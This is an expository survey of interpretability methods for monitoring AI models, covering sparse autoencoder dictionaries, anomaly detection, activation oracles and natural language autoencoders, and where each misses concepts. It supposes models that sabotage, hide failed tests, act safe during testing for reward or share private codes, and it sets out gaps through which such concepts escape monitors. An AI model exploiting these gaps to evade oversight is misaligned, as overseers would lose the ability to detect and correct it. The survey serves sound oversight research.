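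Other concepts have more complicated shapes. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) finds that models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a line for the size of the number with circles for repeating properties such as its last digit. A dictionary of directions has to cut such a curve into pieces, and a larger dictionary can cut it into more. The number of entries would then depend partly on the tool the overseer used.

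Models also form some concepts for a single context. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025), Park, Lee and colleagues placed everyday words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid and gave a model long sequences in which each word was followed by one of its neighbours. The model never saw the grid. As the sequence grew, the model's representations of the words came to resemble the grid, and it became better at predicting which words could come next.

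An overseer with a list of concepts fixed before the run could record "apple" and "bird" correctly throughout this experiment and still miss that "next to" had acquired a new meaning. The overseer could also miss a code that two AI agents agree on during a task. Recording such concepts would require a way to describe them as they form.

### Several explanations of one network

Even if researchers agree to define concepts as causal variables, several sets of variables may fit a network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

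A network could compute XOR in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Or it could check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. "Both inputs are on" is an intermediate concept in the first method but not in the second. An overseer who wants to know whether the network represents "both" would need to know which method it uses.

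Méloux and colleagues searched for parts of the network that reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own. They found 85. The neurons in each part could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that might hold each one's variables. Interventions gave the predicted result every time for 159 mappings, including some for each algorithm.

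In these experiments, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. All of these networks were tiny compared with a language model, and the problem could be milder in large models, which have to do many things in limited space. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks so should explain why the problem would disappear.

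More powerful reading methods make the problem worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies alignment maps, which re-describe an activation in new coordinates so that each variable of a proposed algorithm has its own set. To test a map, researchers run the network on one input, replace one variable's coordinates with those from a second input, convert the result back into an activation and let the network finish. If the output always matches the algorithm's prediction, researchers usually conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

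Sutter and colleagues proved that this conclusion is trivial if the map can be arbitrarily complex. The proof assumes, among other things, that activations preserve all the information in the input and that each layer can lead to any possible output. Under these conditions, for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task, there is a map that makes the network pass the test for that algorithm.

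Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the names came in the same order the second time. A flexible map reached 100 percent agreement with this algorithm even in language models with random weights. The algorithm was evidently in the map, since an untrained model has not learned to complete sentences.

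Two results suggest how to guard against this. With linear maps, agreement approached 100 percent only in the trained model, and it rose roughly in step with the model's improvement on the task. The flexible map did badly on test sentences containing names that were not in its training data. Overseers can therefore restrict the map or test it on new material, but restricting it assumes something about how the model stores concepts, which is part of what they were trying to find out.

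Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but affects nothing later in the model. A separate direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". To see how a false feature could arise, suppose the added neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the verb direction is −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". A sentence about one man is then represented as (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman as (2, −1).

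If researchers choose a direction halfway between the two and replace the man's value along it with the woman's, the activation moves to (0, 1) and the model writes "are". Gender then appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the idle neuron in normal operation. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models, in grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The editing test that established "Texas" as a step towards "Austin" is therefore good evidence only when the researchers had little freedom to search for an edit that works.

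*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that even a fixed network and a fixed causal model can be aligned in several ways. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), researchers cannot locate each variable in the network just by knowing that two models agree under corresponding interventions.

How much this matters depends on what the record is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If two lists of concepts predict a model's behaviour equally well, an overseer who wants to predict or steer it could use either. The choice of list matters much more when the overseer wants to show that a concept is absent. If "sabotage" appears in one adequate list but not in another, the overseer cannot clear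 the model by pointing to the list that omits it.

### The objection from complexity

At least one good decomposition may exist even if it isn't unique, but Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that people could find or use one. They argue that large neural networks are complex systems, whose behaviour comes from many interacting parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules, and a model that fills terabytes may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp. They would start with higher-level patterns in a model's representations and work downwards only where necessary.

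*Reverse engineering*, a page from a review of AI safety research, describes the programme they criticise as decomposing a model into interacting components and stating what each one computes. The page estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work on this full time, and it includes the essay in its list of critiques.

One possible reply is that an overseer does not need a short explanation, because a computer can search a long record. Another is that the weather is a poor comparison, because researchers can edit a network's activations and run it again, as in the Dallas experiment.

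These replies work well for particular concepts and small parts of a computation. They give less support to the claim that a list is complete, which depends on the parts nobody has looked at. If a behaviour arises from thousands of weak influences, a record might contain them all without any entry an overseer would recognise as the cause. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own approach also reads activations, so their objection applies only to requiring a full decomposition before trusting internal monitoring.

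### Detecting unusual causes without naming them

In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano, a co-author of the SmartVault thought experiment, proposed a method that doesn't need a list of concepts. Researchers would look for an explanation of why the model produces its outputs in a set of trusted cases. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for each output in new cases. If it doesn't account for an output, they would raise an alarm, even if the output looked normal.

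Suppose the SmartVault's predictor shows the diamond on camera if either of two internal variables is 1. The first is 1 when the diamond is there, and the second is 1 when someone has tampered with the camera. In every trusted case the second variable is 0, so the first alone explains the picture. If a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera, the first variable becomes 0 and the second becomes 1. The picture is the same, but holding the second variable at its usual value of 0 would make the diamond disappear from it. A monitor could detect this without any information linking either variable to diamonds or cameras.

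This would avoid the labelling problem, and it could work for a concept that no person has a word for. But the overseer would learn much less from an alarm. A new kind of lock might keep the diamond in place for a reason absent from the trusted cases, and the alarm would not distinguish this from a theft. Somebody would have to investigate, possibly with the methods the proposal was meant to avoid.

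The trusted cases also have to be free of the behaviour the overseer fears. If a model already gives good answers during testing because it expects a reward for appearing safe, that motive is part of the normal explanation, and the monitor will not raise an alarm as long as the model behaves well for the same reason.

Under this proposal, several explanations can still fit the same cases. "The diamond is there" explains all the trusted pictures, but so does "the diamond is there or someone has tampered with the camera". A monitor that used the second explanation would treat the theft as normal. It could instead raise an alarm whenever any explanation that fits the trusted cases does not hold in the new one, which would catch the theft but also cause more false alarms. Both versions need a precise standard for what counts as an explanation of a network's behaviour, and a way to find such explanations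 in models with billions of parameters.

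## How much of a model feature dictionaries cover

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand, so the dictionary is one of the closest existing approximations to a record of every concept a model uses. Its coverage depends on which concepts have a feature in the dictionary and whether each feature is active whenever its concept is present.

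### From an activation to a list of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which calculates how strongly each feature is present, and a decoder, which uses those strengths to rebuild the activation. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Their version handles an activation x as follows:

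1. For each feature i, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation and adds a constant: wᵢ · x + bᵢ.
2. It sets negative results to zero. The result is fᵢ, the strength of feature i.
3. The decoder multiplies each strength by the feature's direction dᵢ and adds everything up, along with a constant vector c: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + ...
4. During training, a loss function scores the outcome, and the software adjusts the weights, constants and directions to reduce it:

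loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × (f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + ...)

The encoder is in effect millions of probes side by side, except that training determines what each one detects. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, penalises active features, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstructing accurately and using fewer features. The sparsity term multiplies each strength by the length of its direction, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long.

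The penalty also distorts the readings. Suppose an activation contains a single feature with strength a and a direction of length 1. The autoencoder is trained to minimise (a − f)² + λf, where f is its reading of the feature's strength, which gives f = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, a feature of strength 1 reads 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 or less reads 0.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* by replacing the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the reconstruction error. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k features, however many concepts the model represents at that token.

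### Labelling the features

Training produces numbered features, which people name by reading the passages in which they are most active. Templeton and colleagues concluded that one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet represented a broad range of errors in code. It was active on a misspelled variable in a Python program, on the same mistake in two other programming languages, and on division by zero, but not on typos in English prose. A reader who had seen only the Python example might have labelled it "typo". When the researchers artificially increased the feature's activity on a correct program, the model made up an error message.

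Nobody can label and check millions of features by hand, so researchers have models do most of the work. Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for a random sample of features, then used them to predict where each feature would be active in new text. For four easily described features, it also rated how well passages matched the label, using about 1,000 activations of each. Passages with strong activations matched the labels well, and those with weak activations matched less well.

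These ratings test whether the concept is present when the feature is active. To conclude that a model isn't using a concept, an overseer needs to know the reverse, that the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this harder to measure, partly because it is hard to produce an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they confirmed that the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on the opening of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

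A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that says the feature is active on every "stop" gets a high score on one automated test, although it is wrong for most uses of the word. An overseer who relied on that label would assume that the monitor covered cases it actually misses.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

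The three dictionaries covered one layer, halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| Medium | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
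| Large | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Most dead features are probably wasted capacity. But a working feature for a concept that appears once in 100 million tokens would also be counted as dead about nine times in ten.

A dictionary can explain 65 percent of the variance while containing far fewer than 65 percent of the concepts, because variance depends on squared strength and a few strong features can account for most of it. Suppose an activation consists of one feature with strength 8 and 36 features with strength 1, all at right angles to one another, and that the average activation is zero. The squared strengths add up to 100. A dictionary that contains only the strong feature explains 64 percent of the variance but lists only one of the 37 concepts.

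A more direct test is to look in the dictionary for concepts the model can demonstrably use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the name of each borough, took the five most active features on the last token, and had Claude describe them. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that borough. Even in the largest dictionary, they found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

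The missing boroughs may still appear in the record as combinations of more general features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City. An overseer could recover a concept this way only by knowing which combination to look for.

Templeton and colleagues did not believe they had found nearly all of the model's features, even in the one layer they studied, and thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short. They had no estimate of the total. They thought that finding every feature in every layer by this method would take much more computation than training the model.

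### How rare a concept can be

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how often it occurs. Templeton and colleagues checked between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Often-mentioned elements almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones mostly did not.

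In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features in use. The largest dictionary had about 12 million features in use, so its threshold was slightly rarer than one mention in 12 million tokens. For an even chance of covering a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion features in use, or about 2.9 billion in total if 65 percent were still dead at that size.

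The computation needed to train a dictionary grows faster than the dictionary itself. Templeton and colleagues suggest that if an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples to learn a concept, the amount of training text should grow in proportion to the number of features. Computation is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so it grows with the square of the number of features. Going from 12 million features in use to a billion, an increase of about 83 times, would therefore take about 7,000 times as much computation.

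This is a problem for an overseer interested in sabotage or evaluation awareness, since ordinary web text may rarely mention the specific forms that matter. Researchers might capture such concepts more easily by adding passages about them to the dictionary's training text. That could work if coverage depends on how often a concept appears in that text rather than in the model's training text. Templeton and colleagues could not tell which mattered because the two texts were so similar. Adding passages would not help with concepts nobody thought of, which are much of the reason for using a dictionary instead of a probe.

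### Replacing the activation with its reconstruction

Researchers can test whether the missing part matters by replacing the original activation with the reconstruction and letting the model finish its forward pass. Gao and colleagues did this with GPT-4, using a dictionary of 16 million features, of which only 7 percent were dead. They trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens at a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent as much compute.

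An older measure makes the same dictionary look nearly perfect. It compares the reconstruction with the result of setting the whole activation to zero:

fidelity = (loss with zeros − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2 percent, but zeroing the activation raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. For example, if the normal loss were 2 and zeroing raised it to 12, a reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would score 98.2 percent. A language model's loss falls slowly as training compute increases, so a difference of 0.18 could represent a great deal of compute.

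Neither measure shows which concepts are missing. Both average over ordinary text, so a dictionary could lose a rare concept with almost no effect on the score. Better reconstruction does not guarantee better features either. An infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for each possible activation would explain nothing, but Gao and colleagues point out that it could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature.

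### What larger dictionaries still leave out

Some of the error may persist in practical dictionaries of any size. Gao and colleagues used their GPT-4 results to fit a formula that predicts the unexplained share of the variance from the size of the dictionary and the number of active features. With 128 active features, it predicts that about 23 percent is unexplained for a dictionary of 16 million features and 20 percent for a billion, levelling off at about 18 percent as the dictionary grows. The formula cannot hold at every size, given the perfect but useless dictionary just described. But over the range they tested, it fit the results substantially better with a constant error term than without one. They also found that larger language models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same accuracy.

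Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error, x − x̂, in three open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They fitted a linear map that predicts the error from the original activation. If a dictionary lacks certain directions altogether, the error will contain the activation's components along those directions, which a linear map can predict. The map accounted for 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary.

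The remaining, nonlinear part is harder to explain as missing features. In the middle layers, with the number of active features fixed, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude. New autoencoders trained on it reconstructed it less well than the linear part, and their features were harder to interpret. Yet it affected the model's predictions in proportion to its size, so an overseer cannot dismiss it as noise. Engels and colleagues reduced it by using dictionary outputs from earlier layers, but choosing better feature strengths at the same layer helped only slightly.

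A monitor can calculate the reconstruction error at each token, because it has both the activation and the reconstruction. A large error means the record for that token is poor. A small error is weaker evidence that the record is good, since missing a weakly represented concept adds little to the error. A second dictionary several times larger would often not capture what the first one missed, because larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones.

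### Features that go silent

Some failures don't show up in the reconstruction error. As dictionaries grow, general features tend to split into specific ones. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the medium one had two and the largest had eleven. An overseer can deal with this by watching all eleven.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a more serious problem. They looked for features that identify a word's first letter, because the right answer is easy to check. One feature in a dictionary for Google's model Gemma 2 2B was active on words beginning with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that were correct with the share of S words it detected, was 0.81 out of 1. But it did not activate on the word "short", even though the model could spell the word and a probe correctly detected the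 S.

The dictionary also had a feature for the word "short", whose direction included a component of "starts with S". This component was about a fifth as large as the main feature's, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that word, so the component contributed about the same amount. Removing the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but removing it after taking out the S component had no significant effect. The model was still using the information, but an overseer watching the main feature would have missed it.

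Chanin and colleagues call this absorption and trace it to the sparsity rule. "Short" always begins with S, so the general concept is active whenever the specific one is. If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty used for Claude 3 Sonnet is 2λ when both are listed. Using a single feature that points halfway between them, with strength √2, gives the same activation and reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the version with the gap scores better.

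They confirmed this with an artificial example of four known features in 50 dimensions. When the features were active independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature was active only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one. Absorption also occurred in all of the several hundred language-model dictionaries they tested, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. They think their measure probably understates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place.

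Deception is a general concept with many specific forms. If a dictionary has one feature for deception and another for "hiding failed tests", the deception feature might activate on deception in novels and scams but not when a model hides failed tests. An overseer who had checked the deception feature on a hundred ordinary examples might never discover the gap.

### Different dictionaries for one model

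Comparing two dictionaries feature by feature might show whether one contains everything in the other plus more detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving features between dictionaries of different sizes for the same model. If adding a feature from the larger dictionary improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the smaller one was missing that information, whereas if the reconstruction gets worse, the feature duplicates information the smaller one already had.

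When features from a 1,536-entry dictionary for the small model GPT-2 were added to a 768-entry one, those unlike anything in the smaller dictionary (cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve the reconstruction of the model's activations, while closer matches tended to worsen it. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely, as well as having coarser entries.

Larger dictionaries also merge concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine features, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do it with one active at a time, which fits the sparsity rule better. Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in real dictionaries by training a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. The second autoencoder split a feature for Einstein into parts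 that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". An overseer who searched the larger dictionary's record for "scientist" could miss the concept when the record listed only "Einstein".

Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations, changing only the random starting numbers. Dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features between runs. Dictionaries trained with the TopK rule varied more than those trained with the older penalty.

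How bad this is depends on what the other 70 percent contain. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Together, however, they cover regions of the activation that do reappear, though each run divides those regions into different features. Similarly, two people could describe every location on a map using different pairs of directions, one using north and east and the other northeast and southeast.

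This makes the 30 percent figure less alarming as a measure of lost information. It is still a problem for a list of named concepts, because an overseer needs to know whether "sabotage" has an entry, and that may depend on a random number. Checking that two dictionaries perform equally well would not settle the question, because similar performance does not guarantee similar features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes. Using several dictionaries together would help with the missing entries but would take several times as much computation.

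### Dictionary features compared with probes

A probe is the alternative to a dictionary feature for detecting a concept chosen in advance. Chanin and colleagues compared the two at detecting a token's first letter, pairing each of 26 probes with the dictionary feature most like it. None of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection for its Gemma 2 models, performed as well as the probes. Features in sparser dictionaries tended to raise few false alarms but miss many cases, and those in denser dictionaries had the opposite problem.

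Identifying a word's first letter may be an unusually hard test for a dictionary, since every word has one and thousands of more specific concepts could absorb each letter. The probes also learned from labelled examples. But an overseer looking for one particular kind of misbehaviour can often produce labelled examples too, and would then have little reason to prefer a single dictionary feature over a probe.

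On 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's language or sentiment, Gao and colleagues found that the best single feature usually did better than the best single number in the activation. This result looks better for dictionaries, but a single number is a much weaker baseline than a probe, which combines all the numbers.

Templeton and colleagues compared dictionary features with probes built from the same few prompts they had used to find the features. They made each probe by subtracting the activations for prompts without the concept from those for prompts with it. They could not tell what any of the probes represented from the passages that activated it most strongly. Adding a probe's direction to an activation mostly failed to change the model's behaviour as intended, even where the dictionary feature had worked. This suggests that dictionary features are easier to interpret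 and use when examples are scarce, but it does not show that they detect concepts more reliably.

The better argument for dictionaries is that they can reveal a concept nobody would have chosen to probe for. When asked to forget a word, Claude 3 Sonnet claimed that it had, though a model of its kind cannot do so. Templeton and colleagues found that a feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer, which they say they might not have predicted. When they set the feature to twice its usual maximum, the model revealed the word and said it could not forget it.

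In another example, the network that learned Othello tracked which squares belonged to the player about to move and which to the opponent. Researchers had at first assumed that it tracked which squares held black or white pieces. Templeton and colleagues note that a dictionary would not have depended on this assumption. But they also cite a 2024 report by Robert Aizi in which dictionaries did badly on Othello, with sparse autoencoders finding only 9 of 180 features of the board.

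### Dictionaries for larger models and longer texts

The engineering has advanced considerably since 2024. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. According to Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, recording one layer's activations for 3 billion tokens took about 33 terabytes after compression. A machine with eight graphics processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten such machines could record all 3 billion in about six hours. The researchers could then use features from the dictionary to change the model's written reasoning while the model was producing it.

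These results show that model size no longer prevents researchers from building a dictionary. They provide little evidence about coverage, and Goodfire gives no figures for it. The amount of text alone probably limits coverage, since a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear about three times in this training data. If the rarity rule for Claude 3 Sonnet also holds for Kimi K2, a dictionary would need about a billion features in use to include concepts that rare.

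A larger dictionary does not shorten the record. With 300 active features per token, a thousand-token answer produces 300,000 entries, many about grammar or individual words. In June 2026, Anthropic published preliminary work on a variant that averages the activations over a whole conversation turn and lists the features of the average. With that variant, the same answer might produce only 300 entries.

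In one example conversation, an AI assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The researchers studied the conversation with dictionaries trained on the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The strongest features in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest in the averaged version was about incorrect answers to number puzzles, which is much closer to what an overseer would want to know. A Claude model compared lists of features from the two dictionaries and preferred the averaged list as a full description of a turn 77 percent of the time. But when it had to identify which of ten turns a list came from, it was right 74 percent of the time with the averaged list and 95 percent with the ordinary one.

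Averaging makes brief concepts harder to detect. If "delete the backups" is active at five tokens in a thousand-token turn, the average contains it at half a percent of its original strength, and the sparsity rule may remove it. The average for an answer is also incomplete until the model finishes writing, which is too late to stop a tool call made partway through.

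## Translating internal states into sentences

A dictionary of features can show that "rabbit" is active at some token, but not that the model has chosen "rabbit" to end the next line of a poem. Several research groups have trained language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which can express such relations and don't require a fixed list of concepts.

### Questions with known answers

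Some of these systems answer questions about an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from LatentQA, a method developed by Pan and colleagues. A user tells a model to work a paradox about quantum mechanics into its next response, then asks whether it has an interesting idea to discuss. Researchers record activations from this exchange and train a second model to answer questions about them, such as how the assistant engages the user. They can grade the answers because they know the user's instruction.

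In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues named models of this kind "activation oracles". They showed that oracles answer better if they are first trained to reproduce a text from its activations.

Researchers can train oracles, like probes for goals, only on activations whose contents the researchers already know. An oracle that answers questions about private plans is therefore extrapolating from easier cases, such as a topic planted in a prompt.

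The wording of a question can also bias the answer. If an overseer asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may simply guess yes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percent in either direction. When asked about a model's answer to a question on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained the oracles on only one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

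### A description that has to rebuild the activation

A natural language autoencoder needs no known answers, because the activation itself provides the check. In the version that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed at Anthropic, one round of training goes as follows:

1. The model under study processes some text, and the researchers record its activation h at one layer and one token.
2. The verbalizer, a copy of that model, receives a fixed prompt in which h takes the place of one token's vector. It writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
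3. The reconstructor, another copy that stops at the layer where h came from, receives only the description. A learned linear map and shift turn its last activation into an estimate, ĥ.
4. The loss is the squared distance between the two, |h − ĥ|².

The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and report the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − (average loss) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)

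Plain copies of the model do not work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a token's vector and writes nonsense. Training therefore began with summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and listed the four or five things a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations at those points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the pair typically explained 30 to 40 percent of the variance.

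The two models then trained together. The reconstructor learned by regression, adjusting its weights to reduce the error. The verbalizer learned by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces different outputs and becomes more likely to repeat those that receive a higher reward. The reward was higher when the reconstructor's output was closer to h, and a penalty kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point. The trained autoencoders, for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, explained 60 to 80 percent of the variance.

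The loss does not require the descriptions to be in readable English. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalizers began to write garbled text while the variance explained went up. The researchers checked the finished autoencoders for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the text.

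Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the summaries may bias the descriptions. Training on the summaries teaches the verbalizer to write what Claude would expect a model to be thinking, which resembles the human simulator in the SmartVault example. Later training corrects a wrong expectation only if doing so improves the reconstruction.

### What the missing 20 to 40 percent means

If an autoencoder explains 70 percent of the variance, its reconstructor failed to recover the other 30 percent from the description. The description may have left something out, or the reconstructor may have decoded it incorrectly. As with dictionaries, the missing 30 percent could contain far more or far less than 30 percent of the concepts.

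An overseer who reads the description may learn less than 70 percent of what the activation contains, because the reconstructor can raise the score by filling in whatever usually accompanies the things the description mentions. Given "a French legal contract", it could add French grammar and legal vocabulary that the description never lists.

The verbalizer also has to be selective, because if 300 features are active at a token, a 500-token description would have fewer than two tokens for each. Weakly represented concepts add little to the score, so the reward favours describing strong concepts over weak but alarming ones.

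Longer training can make this worse. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rebuilt the method for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and trained it for 500 steps. In one test, the model answered maths problems without writing out its working, and a judge checked whether the description named a plausible technique for solving them. Another tested whether descriptions revealed when a book excerpt was written. Both scores rose during the first 100 steps and then fell, although the reconstruction kept improving.

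### Changing a rhyme by editing the description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a description captured something the model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

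The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words such as "carrot", which became "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one to get a difference Δ, and added a multiple of it to the real activation at the line break:

h_edited = h + α × |h| × Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. At α of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The plan may have been spread over several tokens, or the model may have used it mainly at another layer.

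The result is good evidence that the model represented a rhyme before it began the second line. It is weaker evidence that the whole description was accurate, because adding a "mouse" direction might make the model more likely to write "mouse" even if the rest of the description was wrong.

A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token in the prompt and applied the resulting difference to the model. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect. Neither word names a number, so the edit probably changed how the model represented the reward. But small changes to the prompt affected how often the model chose even numbers,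 and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### False details and recurring themes

The descriptions often contain invented details. For the carrot couplet, they referred to an earlier line that was not in the prompt, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet". To see which claims are reliable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 autoencoder on ordinary texts and had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare the claims in each description with the text.

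Claims about themes were right more often than claims about specifics. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description gave the correct subject but named a source that the passage did not mention. Most false claims were related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The verbalizer describes each activation separately, so an invented name may not come up twice, whereas the subject of a passage stays the same from one token to the next. However, repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations can be similar and the verbalizer may make the same mistake about each.

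The reconstructor is a poor check on individual claims. Deleting a true claim led to a worse reconstruction, on average, than deleting a false one, but the results for single texts were noisy. The rate of false claims also stayed about the same throughout training.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a false description of an activation can still contain enough information to identify it. If a verbalizer names the same wrong king whenever a text concerns a certain Korean dynasty, the reconstructor can learn that the name signals the dynasty. The false claim then improves the reconstruction, so training doesn't discourage it. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting false claims related to the text did more damage than deleting unrelated ones.

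Chalnev, who independently developed a similar system, found the same gap between identifying an activation and describing it. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the system's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Chalnev concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that "the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good". *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses each claim in a description separately instead of relying on how well the whole text reconstructs the activation.

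Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by adding 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. When they had applied this reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague. The judge can check only claims about the text. It has no passage to compare with a claim such as "the model wants to mislead the grader", so the reliability of such claims may differ from that of claims about Korean history.

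### Which layer to read, and at what cost

Each of Anthropic's autoencoders reads a single layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the choice of layer can determine what an overseer learns. On a model with a planted goal, an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the midpoint produced terms for the goal, while autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

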